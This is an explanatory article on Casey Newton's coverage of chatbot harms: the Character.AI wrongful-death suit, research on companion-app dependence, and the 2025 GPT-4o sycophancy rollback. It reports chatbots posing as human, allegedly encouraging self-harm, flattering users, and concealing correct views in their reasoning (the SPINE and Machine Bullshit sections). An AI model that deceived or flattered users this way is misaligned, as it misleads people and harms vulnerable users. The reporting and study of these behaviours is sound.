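# Casey Newton on chatbot harms: companion apps, Character.AI and sycophancy

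## Newton's reporting and the Character.AI lawsuit

Casey Newton is a technology journalist who became known for covering social networks and now writes mostly about artificial intelligence. He was the Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, a technology news site, for many years before founding the newsletter Platformer in October 2020. Two years later, he and Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, started Hard Fork, a weekly Times podcast. In *Leaving The Times*, Roose recalls that the show soon turned almost entirely to AI, and lists "the perils of chatbot companionship" among its subjects. Hard Fork ended in August 2026, when the two hosts left to start a company. Since October 2026, they have hosted Machine Gods, a twice-weekly show, in partnership with the US public broadcaster NPR (2026).

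Newton discloses in his AI columns that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google, so Newton's criticism of either company could help his boyfriend's employer.

Newton's main argument about chatbots is that their makers face the incentives that shaped social networks, with a product that gives them a better understanding of their users. The argument applies more strongly to some products than to others. A companion app, such as Character.AI, Replika or Nomi, is a chatbot sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is sold mainly for tasks and information. Some people also use general assistants for company, and a few fall in love with them, so the labels describe how companies sell the products rather than how each person uses them.

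Companion apps drew wide public attention in October 2024, when a Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI over the death of her son.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational language model. They left in November 2021 to found Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Users of the app chat with "Characters", which imitate anyone from a fantasy heroine to a job interviewer. Users create most of the Characters by typing in a name and a description, and the company's language model generates the replies. Basic use was free, and a premium version cost $9.99 a month.

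Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, at age 14. He talked to many Characters, but mostly to ones modeled on figures from *Game of Thrones*, and some of those conversations were romantic and sexual. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he grew withdrawn over the following months, quit his school basketball team and did worse in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and attributed his troubles to social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024. This account comes from the judge's summary of Garcia's complaint, in an order she attached to her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025).

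Garcia sued the company, both founders and Google in federal court in Florida. She also sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, but later dropped it from the case. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, deceptive trade practices and product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for dangerous goods. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes the suit as the first for wrongful death against an AI chatbot company. Tech Justice Law is one of the two organizations that represented the family, so its page presents one side's case.

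Google was a defendant because it had kept close ties to the startup. In August 2024 it rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Garcia alleged that the underlying model originated at Google, that Google had refused to release LaMDA on safety grounds, and that Character.AI could not have run without Google's cloud computing.

Garcia's complaint centered on the claim that the app was defectively designed. She put the most blame on how the company had built Characters to pass for people. They typed hesitations such as "Uhm", an ellipsis appeared while they "wrote", and many insisted they were human when asked. She also said the app lacked age checks, a way to report trouble, and a setting to block indecent content. In her account, a boy of 14 believes the text comes from someone who cares about him, becomes attached, and spends more and more time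 in the app and less with other people. When he brings up suicide, the app has no safeguard that responds. Garcia also alleged that the company used Sewell's data to hold his attention and so collect more data to train its models. This last allegation is the part of the complaint closest to what Newton later argued.

Some of this is better documented than the rest. There is good evidence of what the app produced and what Sewell typed, because the chat logs exist and Garcia submitted extracts from them. But she told senators that she had not been allowed to read some of his messages because the company had claimed them as trade secrets. The usual figure for general use of the app, an average of two hours a day, comes from a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that invested in the company in March 2023. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025), a magazine feature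 that Tech Justice Law hosts, gives this figure alongside users' own stories of eight-hour sessions and missed exams. An investor had good reason to promote the two-hour figure, and it doesn't measure how using the app affected people.

### What the court decided

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's free speech clause barred all of Garcia's claims, because a Character's replies are speech that users have a right to receive. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from AEI, a think tank sympathetic to the defense, quotes the company's motion on the many courts that had dismissed suits over "allegedly harmful speech", including speech that plaintiffs blamed for a minor's suicide. The defense lawyers also warned of a chilling effect on the AI industry.

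Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss in May 2025. Such a motion tests only whether a plaintiff's allegations would support a legal claim if they were true, so Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and did not decide whether they were.

Conway agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a sales ban on behalf of the young men it affected. But that helped the company only if a language model's output counts as speech. The defendants had compared Characters to computer-controlled video game characters and to people on social media, since courts protect both. Conway replied that they had to show *how* the output resembled protected expression, and that they had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She raised a question Justice Amy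 Coney Barrett had asked in a 2024 case about social media moderation, which was whether any person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a language model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

People on different sides have read more into this than she wrote. Tech Justice Law credits her with concluding that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. She did not conclude that, and the company could have raised the defense again with more evidence. A news report on the Free Speech Center's site makes the opposite error, saying she found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech, when she called that right "purported".

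Free speech advocates still disliked the ruling. FIRE, a US civil liberties group, complains on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that Conway gave only a cursory look to a defense that has defeated similar suits against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. The critics have a point, because a Character's reply reads as dialogue, and a reader's right to receive words does not obviously depend on whether a mind composed them. But Barrett's question remains unsettled, and Conway had wanted an explanation from the defendants, who offered her analogies.

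Product liability raised a different problem because American courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products. They have rejected such claims over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. A Florida court had, however, treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when a plaintiff blamed its design for distracting a driver who then hit him. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She counted the missing age check and the human mannerisms as design. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content, though she reasoned that these exchanges were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

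It is hard to say how well that line would have held up at trial. Leaving out an age check is plainly a design decision. A typed stammer is a design decision too, but it reaches the user as words. It explains far better than a missing age check why a teenager would fall for a piece of software, so the strongest part of Garcia's causal argument was also the part closest to speech.

Garcia also wanted the court to apply strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product does even if nobody proves carelessness. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) cites John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University who opposes this. He argues that courts cannot know enough to weigh all the consequences of such a rule, and that it could keep AI systems that do more good than harm off the market. His objection does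 not apply to her negligence claim, which depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care.

Almost everything else in the suit survived as well. Conway held that the company had a duty of care because it had released an app with foreseeable risks that it could control. She let the claims against Google proceed, both as the maker of a component and as a knowing helper. She put off deciding whether a Florida court had power over the two founders. She threw out only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact. Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, cautioned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. He also thought such suits might destroy the AI industry.

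### The ban on minors and the settlement

Character.AI changed its product before any trial began. Until August 2024, according to the complaint, the app was rated suitable for children of 12. After the first lawsuits, the company added safety features for teenagers, including parental controls. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with Characters and introduce a system to sort users by age. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating chatbots' effects on children at the time.

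Character.AI presented the ban as a precedent that went further than its competitors had gone. Lawyers for the families questioned how the company would carry it out, and they worried about what a sudden cutoff would do to young users who had become emotionally dependent on their chatbots. That worry shares a premise with the lawsuits, that some teenagers relied on the app so heavily that losing it could hurt them. The ban is poor evidence that the app had caused a death, because a company facing several lawsuits and a federal inquiry has reason to give up its riskiest customers whether or not it believes the plaintiffs.

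In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The deal covered the company, its founders and Google. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. In one of the other suits, a family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings.

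The Garcia settlement probably became final, but the evidence is a passing line in a news story, which is weaker proof than a court record would be. The court dismissed the case when the parties announced their agreement, but gave them 90 days to complete the deal or, with good cause, reopen the suit. In late February, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still listed the settlement as pending, while an Orlando law firm fought for a share of the fees. The 90 days ran out in early April. By October, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described the suit as settled, though it placed the settlement in 2025.

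The case was settled without a jury deciding the question of causation. The defense could have cited Sewell's diagnosis to argue that he was already unwell for other reasons. Garcia's lawyers could have answered that his decline began shortly after he started using the app. That timing does not prove the app caused his decline, because a teenager who is becoming unhappy may also turn to a chatbot more often.

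On October 12, 2026, soon after the litigation ended, Character Technologies announced that it had entered Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company sell or reorganize itself under a court's supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the platform down if it received no workable bid. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debts and blamed high development costs. Investors had valued it at a billion dollars in March 2023. The bankruptcy complicates the view of Character.AI as a model of how companies profit from lonely users, since its users' long hours in the app did not bring in enough money to keep it solvent.

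### What Newton did with the case

Roose, not Newton, reported the story for the Times, and Hard Fork carried an interview with Garcia. The podcast returned to the company a year later in *Character.AI's Teen Chatbot Crackdown + Elon Musk Groks Wikipedia* (2025). The episode's official description calls the ban on minors "a major development in the world of chatbots and child safety". The description is in the first person plural, so the judgment belongs to both hosts, not Newton alone.

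Newton made his own argument in March 2025, in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. He began with the long, unresolved dispute over whether social networks damage people's mental health, then cited the Garcia suit as a sign that chatbots were about to become the subject of the same dispute. He wrote that a mother had sued "alleging" that Character.AI was to blame, and he did not treat the allegation as proved. His argument did not depend on the allegation, because his evidence came from new research on ChatGPT use and loneliness, and his forecast was based on features that chatbots in general share. He expected chatbots to become more engaging than social media feeds because they adapt to each user, speak in realistic voices and almost always affirm what people tell them.

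He also wrote that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to come across as a productivity tool, whereas Character.AI, Replika and Nomi were deliberately courting people who wanted an emotional connection. On that view, the Garcia case is mainly a warning about companion apps, and it applies to general assistants only to the extent that people use them in the same way. Some people do. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, have since sued OpenAI over his death and his conversations with ChatGPT.

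## Companion apps and emotional dependence

In his March 2025 column for Platformer, Newton warned that sufficiently compelling chatbots will pull people away from human company and may leave them lonelier and more dependent on a synthetic companion they must pay to keep. He saw this as a danger for some users but thought that, for most people, paying for a chatbot girlfriend or friend is "probably fine".

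Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort to the point of feeling distress without it or withdrawing from other people. It differs from heavy use, since a programmer can spend all day with ChatGPT and not miss it on vacation. It also differs from loneliness, a feeling of isolation that people can have whether or not they use chatbots. Newton's warning holds only if time with a chatbot replaces time with people and leaves the user lonelier or more attached to the software.

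### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Newton based the column on two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had just published together. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Each classifier was a language model that checked a chat for one specific thing, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name. No human read the chats. The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. They also received 4,076 responses to a pop-up survey.

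Most of the conversations had little emotional content. The researchers looked closely at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, and most of them rarely or never triggered a typical classifier for emotional signals. The signals came mainly from the tenth of users who triggered each classifier most often, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The signals mostly held steady or declined over the months of the study but grew for a minority of users. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives was responsible.

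The second study was an experiment. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral and professional voice, or a warmer and more expressive one. Some participants received a personal topic each day, some an impersonal one, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

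Questionnaires measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. The table gives the main regression coefficients, which estimate how much each score changed with more daily use, or with voice instead of text. The coefficients adjust for each person's earlier score.

| Outcome (scale) | More daily use | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text |
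|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Socializing with people (0–5) | −0.05 | no significant difference | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The first column matches Newton's worry. People who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But people's loneliness at the start predicted their loneliness at the end far better than their time with the chatbot did.

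The trial also can't show that the extra minutes caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned participants to voice or text, so the groups should have been alike at the start, and the version they used is a likely explanation for any difference at the end. But participants could continue past five minutes for as long as they wanted, so the heavy users selected themselves. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may feel lonelier, see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more, without ChatGPT causing any of it. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for people who were already lonely when they joined, but not for events during the month.

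The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

Phang and colleagues also divided the participants into tenths by total time spent. The tenth who spent the most time showed significant drops in socializing and significant rises in dependence and problematic use. They do not report a change in loneliness for this group, so the evidence linking time to loneliness comes from the regression across all participants. The most common condition in this group was the engaging voice with no set topic.

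Participants in the trial spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. About 70% had never used a companion app. The trial therefore provides little direct evidence about people who spend hours a day with a Character.AI persona, the group Newton was most worried about.

The voice results complicate his forecast that realistic voices would make chatbots more engaging. Participants did spend more time with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day) than with text (4.4 minutes). Yet at equal amounts of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. That advantage faded among those who used the voices longest, and long sessions with the neutral voice were associated with less socializing and more problematic use than long sessions of text. The comparison at equal amounts of use is weaker than it looks because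 the voices led people to talk longer. Matching participants on time means comparing people who chose similar amounts of use, which brings back some of the self-selection that random assignment was meant to remove.

Participants given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence.

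Newton got the main findings right but some details wrong. He said the studies did not show heavy use directly causing loneliness, and he quoted Phang's warning that these were correlations from preliminary work. However, he wrote that the researchers had analyzed more than 4 million conversations from 4,076 people. The figure in the paper is over 3 million conversations, and 4,076 is the number of survey responses. The analysis that matched survey answers to conversations included only about 400 people. He also described the power users in both studies as the top 10% by time spent, which is true only of the trial, although the paper's own summary is also unclear on this point.

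A bigger problem with Newton's reasoning is that he drew opposite causal explanations from the same research. He read the correlation as a sign that lonely people seek out bonds with bots, then a few paragraphs later cited the research as a sign that bots will pull people away from each other. The data fit either explanation, or both.

### Studies of people who use companions

Research on companion apps comes closer to studying the people Newton had in mind. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Only 12% of the users chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their chatbot in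 their own words. Some of that is role-play, but it suggests that companionship is more common on the app than users' stated reasons imply.

Users who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (a coefficient of −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively and among those who confided in it most. But across all users, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. So heavy use of the app alone looks like a poor warning sign, and people's reasons for using it may matter more.

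People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. This again raises the question of what causes what, which a single survey can't answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes too far in reporting that opening up to chatbots "made" some people feel worse, because people who are already unhappy may have more to confide.

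A follow-up helps somewhat because it tracks the same people over time. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start were using them more for companionship and confiding in them more at the second survey, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had done both before. People who were heavily engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. After the researchers adjusted for in-person time, the link between chatbot use and well-being was no longer statistically significant.

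This pattern is better evidence than anything in the ChatGPT trial for Newton's idea that chatbots pull people away from each other, but the support is still modest. The estimated effect of chatbot use on well-being through lost in-person contact was tiny, at −0.02 on a standardized scale. The researchers measured chatbot use and in-person contact both in the second survey, so they can't say which changed first. Chatbot use at the start also did not directly predict well-being a year later.

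Other researchers have found benefits. Zhang and colleagues cite five studies, including work by De Freitas and colleagues and by Maples and colleagues, as evidence that companions can reduce loneliness, give emotional support and help people feel heard. They class the De Freitas work as short-term, and its short duration may explain part of the disagreement. A chatbot could cheer someone up on a bad evening but, over a year of such evenings, replace calls to a friend. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to use a companion app or go without one for many months.

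### Paying to keep a companion

Newton's warning also covered how companion apps make money. He reported in Platformer that Character.AI, Replika and Nomi all sell monthly subscriptions, with benefits that include a longer "memory", so the chatbot retains more of what the user has told it. Replika and Nomi also sell in-app currencies, which users spend on AI-generated "selfies" of the companion, cosmetic items and extra chat features.

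He wanted lawmakers to warn companies off business models that get lonely users hooked and then keep raising the price of the relationship. The fear makes economic sense because a companion that remembers a year of confidences is worth more to its user than a new one, and the company that stores those memories also sets the price of keeping them. An emotionally dependent user would struggle to refuse an increase, because canceling the subscription would feel like losing a partner. Competitors could make it easier to leave by importing a user's history. The maker of the chatbot Grok offers this in its App Store listing to people coming from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. But a person attached to a particular character may not accept a different one, even if it has their chat history.

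Newton gave no example of a company that had raised prices on attached users in this way, so this part of his case is a prediction based on companies' incentives.

### Grok's companion

In July 2025 Newton tested a companion built into a general assistant. Elon Musk's company xAI had just added animated characters to the iPhone version of Grok, including Ani, an anime-style girlfriend. Newton quoted xAI's instructions for Ani, which called for a jealous, possessive partner in a codependent relationship with the user. The instructions thus scripted a version of the dependence that researchers had looked for as an outcome in the ChatGPT trial, though only on the character's side.

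Newton found that Grok's Ani chatbot would readily take part in sexual role-play. Apple's App Store rated Grok for ages 12 and up, and the listing mentioned only infrequent or mild suggestive themes. 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots* quotes his test and cites Apple's guideline 1.1.4, which bars "overtly sexual or pornographic material". If Newton's description was accurate, Ani appears to have broken that rule. His test showed what a user could get from the app, but not how many children used it or how it affected them.

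Apple did not act quickly. In a later Platformer column, *Grok is on the rocks* (2025), Newton noted that the app still had its 12+ rating. By January 2026 the rating was 13+, according to Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews media and technology for families. That change probably had nothing to do with Ani, because Apple was abolishing the 12+ category and reassigning every app based on answers its developer had already given, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025). Common Sense Media tested Grok with accounts set up as teenagers and found that its companions still engaged in erotic role-play with them. The rating seems to have risen again later, since Protect Young Eyes' undated guide for parents, *Grok App Review*, lists it as 16+.

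Apple announced a stricter rule in *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a page of developer news. Any app with a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content will receive a minimum rating of 18+. Developers have until January 12, 2027 to declare whether their apps include such a companion. The rule would cover Ani as Newton described it, but like the old ratings, it relies on developers to describe their products accurately.

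Apple can also remove an app from its store. In November 2026 it pulled Talkie, a companion app with 11 million monthly users, after reports that its characters had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Grok was still in the store that month.

### Newton's proposals

Newton wrote in the March column that chatbots should be a net positive in many people's lives if companies accept that they are partly responsible for their users' mental health. He reasoned that most people get too little emotional support, and that a kind, wise companion in every pocket could bring something like the benefits of therapy to billions.

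He had two practical suggestions for them. One, borrowed from social networks, was to regularly nudge anyone who spends several hours a day in an app. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT that August. Nudges are easy to add and do little harm, but with a threshold of several hours a day, they would not have reached anyone in the ChatGPT trial, including the participants whose dependence rose. They would also interrupt the heavy Character.AI users who seem to be doing well.

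He also suggested looking for early signs of an unhealthy relationship, perhaps with classifiers like the ones OpenAI had used in its research. This fits the evidence better, since a classifier can detect what someone uses a chatbot for as well as how long they use it. But Phang and colleagues had checked each classifier against only a small set of examples. They expected some mistakes and offered the results as a description of broad patterns rather than a precise account of individual conversations. Newton's proposal would require the classifiers to flag individual people, and a company using them this way would need to know how often they were wrong and what to do for the users they flagged.

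## Sycophancy and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it lavish praise on people who had only asked for help, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT is a general assistant, unlike companion apps, which openly sell affection. The episode is Newton's clearest example of a company training a chatbot to please its users.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at the expense of truth or their interests. Kind wording alone doesn't make an answer sycophantic. Suppose someone sends a chatbot a café budget that leaves out rent and writes, "I'm so excited about this that I'm quitting my job on Friday."

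| Kind of answer | Reply |
|---|---|
| Polite | Thank you for sharing this. The budget leaves out rent, so the profit figure is too high. |
| Warm | I can tell how much this means to you. Please look at the budget again before Friday, because there's no rent in it. |
| Honest encouragement | Your menu and prices are well worked out. Add the rent, and if the numbers still hold, you have a plan to take to a bank. |
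| Sycophantic | This is brilliant, and you've thought of everything. Trust yourself and quit! |

Only the last reply hides the problem. Agreement can also be correct, for example when a budget is sound. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

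### How training can reward flattery

Newton took his explanation of sycophancy from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues. The explanation concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model toward the answers people prefer.

RLHF usually starts with a model that can already hold a conversation. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. A second model, called a reward model, learns from those choices to score answers. The company then has the chatbot write many answers and adjusts it so that high-scoring ones become more likely. If the raters slightly prefer answers that praise them, the reward model will score praise slightly higher, and the final step will make the chatbot praise people more, even if nobody asked for flattery.

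A slight preference for flattery can change which answer wins. In a standard reward model, an answer that scores *d* points higher than another wins the comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). Suppose people judging only the advice would pick the candid reply about the café over the flattering one 54% of the time, a lead of 0.16 points. Suppose they also pick the more flattering of two equally useful replies 56% of the time, an advantage of 0.24 points. Together, these preferences put the flattering reply ahead by 0.08 points, so it wins 52% of comparisons.

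Training can turn that narrow win into frequent flattery. Companies usually penalize the model, with strength β, for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. Under the standard formula, training to completion multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.08/β). If β is 0.05, a chatbot that initially gave each reply half the time would end up giving the flattering one about five times in six.

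The numbers are invented, but the 56% is plausible. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. The raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal. When the researchers optimized answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

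"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Later work has weakened the idea that raters are mainly to blame. In three sets of human preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who did their research at Meta, found that raters preferred the more validating answer more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often by the most where agreement was appropriate. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models already had at least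 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

Yang and colleagues conclude that much of the sycophancy comes from the text and example answers that developers choose, which puts more of the blame on companies and less on users. But the models they studied learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, not from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by users of a live product. Their finding may explain why most chatbots are somewhat sycophantic, but not why one suddenly became much worse.

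### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise from the chatbot. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, picked out a reply that called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". Newton listed more worrying cases, including one in which ChatGPT congratulated someone for stopping their prescribed medication.

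OpenAI's short post announcing the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer post on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

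This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal but kept the other changes. The two posts also don't make clear how new the signal was, because the first describes thumbs ratings as a routine part of teaching the models.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users who liked the update. It later said this was "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

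By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let personality problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned an opt-in trial stage for some updates and fuller notes on each update's known limitations.

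### Newton's column

Newton responded on April 29 in Platformer's *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend*. He treated "glazing", slang for this kind of flattery, as a problem for the whole industry, and began with Meta, which had launched its Meta AI app that day. A former Meta engineer had published part of the app's system prompt, which included instructions to avoid being neutral and always "show some personality". A Meta spokesperson told Newton that the aim was to make conversations enjoyable and interesting rather than to drive engagement, but Newton doubted there was a difference.

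The prompt is weak evidence of sycophancy, because a chatbot can have a strong personality and still disagree with people. His other example is more relevant. Earlier that month, Meta had been caught gaming Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Newton reported, only as a theory, that Meta had tuned its entry to flatter the voters. Later data suggest that this tactic could work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed data that included Chatbot Arena votes. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more validating answer won by 23.4 percentage points. In a dataset built to study diverse values, with raters from five countries, it lost by 2.3 points.

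Newton overstated the case when he wrote that users "mostly prefer flattery". Their preference depends on who is judging and what they judge, and Sharma and colleagues had found only that people sometimes choose a sycophantic answer over a correct one. A company that tries to rank high on a particular leaderboard can still have a strong incentive to flatter.

Newton named three forces that could restrain sycophancy. One was bad publicity, which worked quickly in April. But people mostly post screenshots of flattery when it is ridiculous, so ordinary flattery attracts much less attention.

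He also thought that a chatbot that always agrees would become less useful and send people to competitors. An experiment at Duke University casts doubt on this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people use one of four versions of the same OpenAI model to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. In a separate test of whether the model kept to the truth when a simulated user pushed back, the version instructed to put accuracy first scored 82%, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and their finished emails were no better or worse. People are unlikely to leave over a drawback they don't notice. But the sycophantic versions earned no higher ratings than the ordinary one, so a company might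 gain little by adding more flattery.

Finally, Newton hoped for models that could tailor their support to what a person needs. Such a model would flatter someone having a bad day and tell someone who claims to be Jesus to seek professional help. The chatbot would need a lot of information about its users, which can make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. OpenAI, which had offered more personalization as part of its remedy, acknowledged in its May post that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

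### From flattery to deception

Newton argued that when people upvote compliments and downvote criticism, they teach models "to conceal their honest observations". He considered this more dangerous than the flattery itself, because it could make more powerful models harder to align with human values, or even to understand.

A chatbot can flatter without concealing anything. Training may have made praise the most likely response to a business plan, without the model representing the plan as bad. The model is concealing something only if it represents the plan as bad internally but praises it in its reply. Researchers can look for this mismatch in a model's internal activity, or in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

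*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for Newton. The researchers used RLHF to train small models to satisfy customers in a simulated shop. In cases where its own information contradicted the claim, one model said a product had the feature a customer wanted 12% of the time before the training and 68% afterward. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. But the models' claims had mostly become unrelated to their beliefs, rather than the opposite of them. Liang and colleagues call this indifference to truth, which differs from the deliberate hiding that Newton described.

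Models' written reasoning provides evidence closer to what he describes. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user insist on a false belief for up to 25 turns. When a model gave in, its reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In one case, DeepSeek described agreeing as a lie in its reasoning and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. That looks like concealment, although the study doesn't show that rewarding compliments caused it.

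In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found no sign that models were concealing a preference for the correct answer. They estimated which multiple-choice answer two small language models favored at each of the successive layers that process text. A preference for the correct answer normally emerged in the later layers, but no strong one formed when the user suggested a wrong answer. These models had to answer immediately with a single letter, while those in the *SPINE* study could reason at length, which may explain the different results.

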